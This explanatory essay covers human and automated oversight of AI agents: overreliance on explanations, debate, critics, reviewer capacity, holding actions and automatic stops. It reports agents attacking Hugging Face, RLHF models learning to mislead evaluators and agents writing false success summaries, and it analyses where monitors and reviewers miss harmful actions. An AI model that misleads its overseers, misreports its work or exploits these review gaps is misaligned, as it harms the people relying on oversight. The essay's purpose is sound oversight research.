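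### Explanations that raise agreement

Experiments with much weaker AI systems had already found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88%.

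The near-identical totals combine two opposite effects. An explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review and highlighted its most positive sentence. A participant who stopped reading there would miss the negative ending. In a pilot study, also highlighting the most negative sentence made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but it reduced the benefit when the AI was right. Explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's.

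Language models in 2020 could not write the kind of explanations they write today, so a researcher wrote a plausible argument by hand for each wrong answer to the law school questions. Jain and colleagues' assistant wrote its own arguments, and the same pattern appeared, so better writing does not seem to have solved the problem.

### The cost of checking

One explanation for these results is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and against the view that people can't help trusting a machine that gives reasons. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither.

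Suppose someone has to find the way out of a large maze, and a correct answer is worth $1 to her. An AI suggests an exit and is right 80% of the time. Solving the maze herself takes effort that she values at 40 cents. Checking the AI's answer takes 35 cents' worth of effort if she follows a written list of turns, and 5 cents' worth if she traces a highlighted path. If she finds an error, she then has to solve the maze herself, which adds 8 cents on average to either kind of check. Assume that checking reveals every error and that she always solves the maze correctly.

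| What she does | Chance of a correct answer | Average effort | Value minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's answer | 80% | 0 | 80 cents |
| Solves the maze alone | 100% | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| Checks written directions | 100% | 43 cents | 57 cents |
| Checks a highlighted path | 100% | 13 cents | 87 cents |

She would probably check an explanation that highlights the path, but if it gives written directions, she would probably ignore them and accept the AI's answer. In a small maze that takes only 5 cents' worth of effort to solve, she would do the work with or without an explanation, so neither kind would change much.

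Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. An explanation that highlighted the path led people to accept fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions were no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent.

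In one version, the path turned blue after going through a wall, which made the AI's error obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though each faced about three wrong suggestions, or roughly 45 in total. This suggests that people will readily reject an AI's answer when its mistake is obvious.

The mazes suited explanations, though, because the path always passed through a wall when the answer was wrong. An agent's account of its work can leave out the detail that would reveal a problem, as when a summary of the aquarium task omits the guessed youth price.

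The same reasoning also predicts that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 98% of the time, accepting its answer would be worth 98 cents and checking the highlighted path about 94 cents. She would start checking again only if a correct answer were worth more, say $10. For someone approving or rejecting an agent's actions, checking pays when:

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × loss it would prevent

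If one command in 1,000 would cause a $500 loss and a check would catch it 80% of the time, each check is worth 40 cents to whoever would bear the loss, or about a minute of work at $24 an hour. The paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have lost nothing, so by this reasoning they had little reason to make even a quick check.

### What an explanation lets a person verify

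Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, makes the stricter argument that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A complete path through a maze does this, but a highlighted sentence in a book review doesn't, because the rest of the review might contradict it. Fok also argues that in most tasks the answer can't easily be verified whatever the explanation, which would account for many of the disappointing results.

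This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations worked better than reasoning, since a rater can compare a quotation with the sentence she is judging. But information that can't verify an answer can still help someone review an agent's work. If the agent in the aquarium task states where it assumed the family lives, the user can immediately reject a wrong assumption, even though a correct assumption wouldn't show that the total is right.

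### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can also make it less convenient to accept an answer without thinking, for example by making people wait for the AI's answer or give their own first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these measures, called *cognitive forcing*, reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. They most helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help least.

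According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of that experiment, cognitive forcing also made people less willing to accept correct advice, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first and then largely ignored the AI similarly missed useful advice. A company that chose its review screen by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily choose the one they perform worst with.

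Convenient answers may also do harm that appears only later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article, describes its author's own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, but it suggests that a short test of a new review tool could miss the tool's main drawback.

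### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Hedges' g, the standardised difference used in the Magentic-UI study, was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). An automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), estimates it at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). If AI help reliably let people keep its correct answers and reject its mistakes, people working with AI would outperform both people and AI working alone.

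These figures can show a loss even when AI improves a person's work. If a person is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI has helped her, but the pair counts as a loss because it does worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining the two when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. Human reviewers are therefore most likely to improve on an AI's judgement in areas where they still outperform it. Jain and colleagues found such an area in the sentences where the assistant's confidence was low.

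An average also weights a needless refusal and a missed disaster equally, and these experiments provide little evidence of how often a human reviewer would prevent a disaster.

### Critiques that point to possible faults

An explanation gives reasons to accept an answer, while a critique points out a possible fault in it. A critique should make checking easier, because the reviewer can go straight to the suspected fault instead of searching the whole answer.

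*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that people identified more flaws when they had model-written critiques, and took little extra time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but people also found more major and critical ones. They drew on the model's critiques for most of the flaws they reported, and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

They also rated answers lower, but only a false alarm rate would show whether they had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

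*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring both hits and false alarms. Models trained at OpenAI to criticise code caught more bugs than people paid to review it. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

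In that experiment, the person mainly reduced false alarms and didn't increase the number of real problems found. The developers who started from GPT-4's code review likewise found few of the defects it had missed. AI critics have almost certainly improved since 2024, but a person working with a better critic won't necessarily contribute more, and may just have fewer false alarms to discard.

### Debates with human judges

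A critique can be wrong or misleading, so it may help to let the other side answer. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. When one AI argued for an answer without an opponent, a stronger model made judges less accurate. In later experiments with AI judges, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

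*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test without a hidden text. The 507 human participants judged claims about scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the group that questioned a single AI defending an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

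The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low. Random guessing would have raised it to about 50%. The final accuracy of the two groups differed by nine percentage points. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the other had 80, which gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −6 to 24 points.

Two other groups also read debates before discussing the question. When they are combined with the main debate group, accuracy across about 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. This makes it more likely that debate helped, but a judge who is right 59% of the time when choosing between two answers is still not a strong safeguard.

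More encouragingly, judges who were more confident were right more often. Across the main group and the group that later discussed the question with other people, judges were right 61% of the time after the debate. The 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or higher out of 100 were right 75% of the time. An organisation could therefore send the less confident verdicts to someone else, which would not have worked with the new Magentic-UI interface. When small groups of judges voted, weighting each vote by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, slightly above the 61% for individual judges. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

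### Hearing both sides without becoming more discerning

People who see arguments for both answers may become more sceptical of the AI without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an early ChatGPT model, which they knew was usually right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

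Participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's initial answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who had read both arguments did better when the AI was wrong, but they moved less towards the AI's answer in general, and there was no sign that they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

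Each participant faced one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the AI had given the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to overrule it. In 40 others, participants had gotten the AI to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both.

Other help from an AI can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched the AI's answers online, some with guidance from the AI. Participants with and without guidance both became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

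### Winning by style

The two sides in a debate may also differ in how well they write. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, and 369 people who had not read the story each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on information the judge had seen first. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

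This does not show that an opponent cannot counter such tactics, because the researchers left the other side's text unchanged when they rewrote an argument. The opponent never had a chance to point out the new fallacy or jargon. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary debates.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

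Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges chose what to focus on, so telling every judge to look at physical evidence might not have the same effect. But the gap fits the idea that people judge better when an argument gives them something to check. The judges could not consult the original story, so they had no way to find a relevant fact that both debaters had left out.

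### When the agent writes its own summary

When an agent summarizes its own work, its claim of success is informative only if the agent makes that claim less often when something has gone wrong. Suppose that 90% of an agent's runs are good and that it writes "all requirements met" after every run. A reviewer who reads this still faces a 10% chance that the run was bad. If the agent wrote it after every good run but only half of the bad ones, that chance would fall to about 5%.

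An honest agent that knows what went wrong will do this anyway. For any other agent, something has to make a false report unattractive. In training, for example, developers could penalise the agent for false claims that reviewers catch. Suppose approval earns the agent one point, admitting a failure earns nothing, and reviewers catch a share q of false claims. A false claim earns 1 − q points on average from approvals and loses q times the penalty. It therefore stops paying when:

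penalty > (1 − q) ÷ q

If reviewers catch half of the false claims, the penalty has to exceed one point. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed nine points, and if they catch one in twenty, 19 points. Claims that take little effort to check therefore make it easier to train the agent to report honestly, as well as helping the reviewer.

However, penalties could lead an agent to write claims that are hard to prove false, like "requirements appear to be met". They also do nothing about mistakes the agent hasn't noticed, such as the one-frame shift in the fly laboratory.

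Training on approval without a reliable check can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. With an imperfect measure of quality as the reward, models learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. In a comparison that rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not train the models to explain their correct answers convincingly, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

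Those models were much weaker than today's, and their tasks were short questions and programs. But the comparison supports Mitchell and colleagues' worry that training on approvals will favour confident summaries. It also shows an honest, correct agent could lose approval because it explains itself badly.

### Whether an opposing critic solves the problem

A second AI, acting as a critic, could read the trace and challenge claims in the agent's summary. If the agent writes that it found all the ticket prices, the critic might reply that no page in the trace shows a youth price. The reviewer can then check that one point instead of reading the whole trace. If this happens often enough, reviewers will catch a larger share of false claims, so a smaller penalty will deter the agent from making them.

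But the critic is biased too if its developers reward it for getting work rejected. A critic that objects to every run is no more informative than an agent that praises every run. The AI monitor that flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no attention was close to this. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people two opposing accounts neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored both.

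Two copies of the same model may also miss the same things. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and had to instruct the debaters to keep their positions distinct. A stronger agent may be harder to catch. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger.

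Critics are more promising when they have to supply something the reviewer can test. For the billing program that ignored refunds, a useful critic would supply a test that includes a refund. The reviewer could run it and see the code fail without having to trust the critic or understand the whole program. None of these experiments compared such critics with an agent's own summary of a long run, so it is unknown how many more errors reviewers would catch with them.

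## Systems that act faster than people can review

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, the system had either finished its work or waited for a person to decide. Agents in ordinary use often keep acting during the review. A reviewer may then have more actions to read than she has time for, or an action may do its damage before she has finished reading about it. A summary that speeds up her reading helps with a large volume of actions, but it does little about damage that takes ten seconds, because even a review cut from four minutes to 40 seconds comes too late.

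### How many harmful actions one reviewer can catch

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour, of which 10 are harmful, and one person reviews them. Without summaries, she reviews 15 actions an hour, at four minutes each, and rejects 80% of the harmful ones she sees. With summaries, she reviews 90 an hour, at 40 seconds each, but rejects only 60% of the harmful ones she sees because the summaries make some of them look reasonable.

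If the reviewer picks actions at random without summaries, her 15 reviews an hour cover 1.5% of the total, so she sees an average of 0.15 harmful actions an hour and catches 0.12. With summaries, she sees 0.9 and catches 0.54. If a software filter first selects 90 suspicious actions an hour, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, she has time to review only a sixth of them without summaries and catches about 1.1 harmful actions. With summaries, she reviews all 90 and catches 4.8.

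| | Reviews per hour | Hit rate | Caught per hour, random choice | Caught per hour, after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without summaries | 15 | 80% | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| With summaries | 90 | 60% | 0.54 | 4.8 |

With summaries, the reviewer catches 4.5 times as many harmful actions, even though each review is worse. Because she can do six times as many reviews, she catches more with summaries unless her hit rate falls below a sixth of 80%, or about 13%. Anthropic's testers refused a similar share of dangerous commands, so reviews could become that poor. The filter helps even more, raising the number caught about ninefold in both rows.

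This argument for summaries holds only while the reviewer is short of time. If a better filter selected just 15 actions an hour, 6 of them harmful, she could spend four minutes on each and catch 4.8 of the harmful ones. With summaries she would catch 3.6 and have most of the hour left over. The company could also hire more reviewers. Six reviewers without summaries could cover all 90 selected actions and catch 6.4 harmful ones an hour, which is 1.6 more than one reviewer with summaries, but the company would have to pay five more people. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm each action does.

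The example leaves out false alarms and fatigue, and both count against the faster method. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of harmless actions, she blocks about eight an hour when she reads all 90 selected actions, but only one or two when she reads 15. At 90 an hour, she would also review 720 actions in an eight-hour day, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after only 50 prompts.

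### Damage in ten seconds

Suppose each harmful action does its damage within ten seconds. The reviewer still identifies 4.8 harmful actions an hour, but only after the damage is done. To prevent the damage, the company has to hold each action until she decides.

If the company held every action for review, 1,000 would join the queue each hour and reviewers would clear 90. After eight hours, 7,280 actions would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another 81 hours. In practice, the agents would spend most of their time waiting for approval and work at 9% of their normal speed.

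Holding only the 90 selected actions would seem to fit the reviewer's capacity exactly, but the queue would still grow. Actions arrive unevenly, and she can't use a quiet five minutes to review actions that haven't arrived yet. If actions arrive at random and each review takes the same time, the average wait before a review begins is:

wait = review time × u ÷ [2 × (1 − u)]

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. With 60 held actions an hour, u is two-thirds and the average wait is 40 seconds. With 80 an hour, the wait is 2 minutes 40 seconds, and with 87 it is nearly ten minutes. At 90, the average wait keeps growing. The reviewer's idle time, a third of the day at 60 actions an hour, keeps the wait short, though a manager may take it as a sign that the company has hired too many people.

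Holding the selected actions does nothing about the two harmful ones an hour that the filter fails to select, which run immediately.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, traded unintentionally for 45 minutes and lost over $460 million as a result. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

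Knight had installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held old code called Power Peg, which no longer checked whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

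From 8:01 that morning until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails with accurate information about the fault. They named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. The more basic problem was that nobody was responsible for reading the emails, but the wording also might not have meant much to a reader who didn't know that Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003.

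Once trading opened, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show each account's limit, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. One account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they had grown evenly and all passed through that account, they would have exceeded its limit within the first second, which is too fast for a person reading a screen to stop trading but not for a program.

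Knight's staff then made the problem worse while trying to repair the router during trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to misbehave like the eighth. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so taking four minutes to decide whether to disconnect the router would have cost about $40 million. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

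Human review could have prevented this a few days earlier, when there was no time pressure. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, and the SEC found that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, but Knight had no written procedure requiring one. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on the risks of brokers' access to markets.

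### Twelve days to trace an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). At ten seconds per item, one person would need over 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read all the messages and files.

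But reading speed does not explain most of the delay. According to OpenAI's incident report, the activity began on July 8, and the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, OpenAI received the alerts that led to its discovery. It connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, 12 days after the activity began and a week after the compromise ended.

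Those alerts came after 11 of the 12 days had passed, and the investigation then took about one day. A better summary of the agents' work might have shortened that last day, but it could have helped during the first 11 only if someone had had a reason to open it. These dates come from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company responded.

### When developers' output doubles

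Knight's staff faced a single fault that they had too little time to stop. Reviewers of AI-written code more often face a steady rise in the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this rise at a software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

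Pull requests per active developer at the company rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

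The percentages make the change look smaller than it was. The table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with a written comment grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People's capacity for careful review seems to have hardly changed, with the extra work going to silent approvals and automated review. However, comments are an imperfect measure of careful review, because a reviewer can read closely and approve silently, or leave a trivial comment.

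The company's usual quality measures barely reflected any of this. He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. This is decent evidence that the company did not start shipping large amounts of code so obviously broken that developers had to remove it.

Merge and reversal rates are much weaker evidence about silent defects. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, and developers reverse a change only after someone notices the fault. If the class-scheduling function with `<=` in place of `<` had gone into this company's code, it would have counted as a successful merge with no reversal until two back-to-back classes caused a complaint. With three times as many pull requests, an unchanged reversal rate also means three times as many reversals.

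Some other evidence is mildly reassuring. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person began reviewing them, so at least some reviewers were engaging with AI-written code. However, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

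This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI raised the number of pull requests per developer by about half, which does not measure useful work. The decline in review is probably not limited to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations and found that human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. For the developers it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review dropped below 30%. That share was about 50% for the same category in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the gap already existed.

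### Explaining a failure and preventing one

An auditor has more time than a live monitor and may also know how the run ended. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much knowing the ending matters, using AI models as the overseers.

The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent reliably failed. In one test, an overseer saw the whole run, learned that it had failed, and chose one step to change and a replacement action for it. The software then restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the new action, and let the same agent continue alone five times. The overseer's score was the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeated its original action.

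In the live test, the overseer followed each run as it unfolded. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or substitute an action of its own, but it could substitute only once per run. It did not know whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed.

| Overseer | Score with hindsight | Score live | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted |
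|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was significantly worse live than with hindsight, while the other three models showed no clear difference. Sol interrupted every failing run and few good ones, but it often intervened too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it stepped in before the point it chose when it could see the whole run. It also used 81% of its interventions to make the agent read another document or record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other overseers. The agent can still make a mistake after reading the document, such as paying the wrong refund ten steps after reading the refund policy.

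Hindsight did not guarantee a good repair either. One agent handled a customer's refunds correctly but then sent her a faulty email. Nine of the 13 models that reviewed the run afterwards rewrote the email, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent failed all five times. Without any intervention, the agent had succeeded in three of five attempts from the same step. Knight's staff made the same kind of mistake when they removed the working code from seven servers.

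The run always waited for the overseer, so the experiment tests the effect of not knowing the ending, not the effect of speed. The scores can't be applied to people, who get tired and read more slowly but may know the customer. The result is tentative even for AI, because the experiment used 62 failing runs in one simulated shop and found a clear gap for only one of four models. But a person watching a live run faces the same problem, since she can't see how it will end and must decide when to step in. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that its best incident investigator will also be its best live monitor. It could test candidates on live runs, some with planted errors and some without.

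Runs in the experiment had an average of 17 irreversible actions. At 40 seconds each, reviewing them would take one person over 11 minutes per run, so that person could supervise about five runs an hour.

### Holding actions, setting limits and stopping automatically

Of the usual remedies, only holding an irreversible action until someone approves it gives a person time to judge the action before it takes effect. The reviewer still has to judge it well, and someone has to decide beforehand which actions to hold. That decision is hard because the same command can delete old build files in one project and source code in another. The company also has to decide what happens when no reviewer answers. If the action goes ahead after ten minutes, an overloaded reviewer approves it by doing nothing. If it waits indefinitely, the delay may also do harm, for example when a customer's order misses the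 price they wanted.

Companies can reduce the number of actions that need approval in advance by making more actions reversible. Instead of deleting files immediately, an agent could move them to a folder that empties after 30 days, or it could hold emails in an outbox for an hour before sending them. The reviewer then has a deadline she can meet, and most actions don't have to wait for her.

A limit set in advance restricts the damage an agent can do between checks. If an agent can spend at most $500 an hour, a person who checks once an hour risks at most $500 between checks, however fast the agent works. But a limit covers only what it counts. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not count orders it had sent and not yet completed. It also had a cap on order prices, which did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before trading opened. Similarly,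 a spending limit would not stop an agent from emailing a confidential file, because sending the email is free.

People therefore have to anticipate a failure before they can choose what to count, and keep revising the limits as they learn. Knight did this poorly. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market, it fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

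An automatic stop halts the whole system when a measurement crosses a threshold. Knight already had one for some of one trading group's strategies, which shut down when they exceeded their loss limits. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. The router took in 212 orders and sent out millions, so almost any threshold would have triggered a stop.

Most warnings are less clear, and then someone has to weigh a needless stop against a late one. Suppose that stopping Knight's router for no reason would have cost $1 million, and that investigating without stopping it would have taken five minutes, at about $10 million a minute if the fault was real. Stopping first is better whenever:

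chance of a real fault × $50 million > chance of a false alarm × $1 million

This holds if the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. A manager is unlikely to calculate this threshold well while losses mount, so she should set it beforehand and give staff permission to act on it. People still have to decide how to stop the agent safely, because halting it halfway through moving a database may be worse than letting it finish. They also have to decide when to restart it, which requires someone to understand what went wrong.

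### Sampling and automated first review

Sampling can't prevent damage that is over in seconds, but it can show how often damage occurs and what the other safeguards miss. In the invented company, the filter passes 910 actions an hour without review, including two harmful ones. If the reviewer checked 15 of these an hour at four minutes each, she would find one harmful action about every 38 hours. She would catch far more, 4.8 an hour, by reviewing the selected actions instead, but nothing else in the example would reveal what kinds of harm the filter overlooks.

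The two jobs need different kinds of review. For the selected actions, quick reviews with summaries caught more. For the sample, the reviewer should work slowly and from the original record, because a summary that hid a problem from the filter could also hide it from her. Real misses are rare, so the company could also plant harmless imitations to test both the filter and the reviewer, although people tend to plant failures they have already thought of.

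Automated first review can keep up with agents, but the alarms it raises still take up people's time. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted every failing run and 12% of the good ones. If one run in 100 were failing, an overseer with those rates would raise about 10 correct alarms and 119 false ones in every 1,000 runs. In the simulated shop, false alarms did almost no harm because the agent usually finished its task anyway. They would matter more if a person had to check every alarm, since only about one in 13 would point to a real problem.

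Someone has to choose how readily the automated reviewer raises an alarm and settle the cases that depend on what the user wanted. The choice of model also matters. Among the five live overseers that Canale and Soulis tested, the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was statistically indistinguishable from the leader, so a company may be able to afford a check before every irreversible action. But DeepSeek wrote over eight times as much text per check as Sol, which keeps the agent waiting longer.

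At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review directed people to the riskiest changes, but it also replaced some human review. The company judged success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show this. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more.
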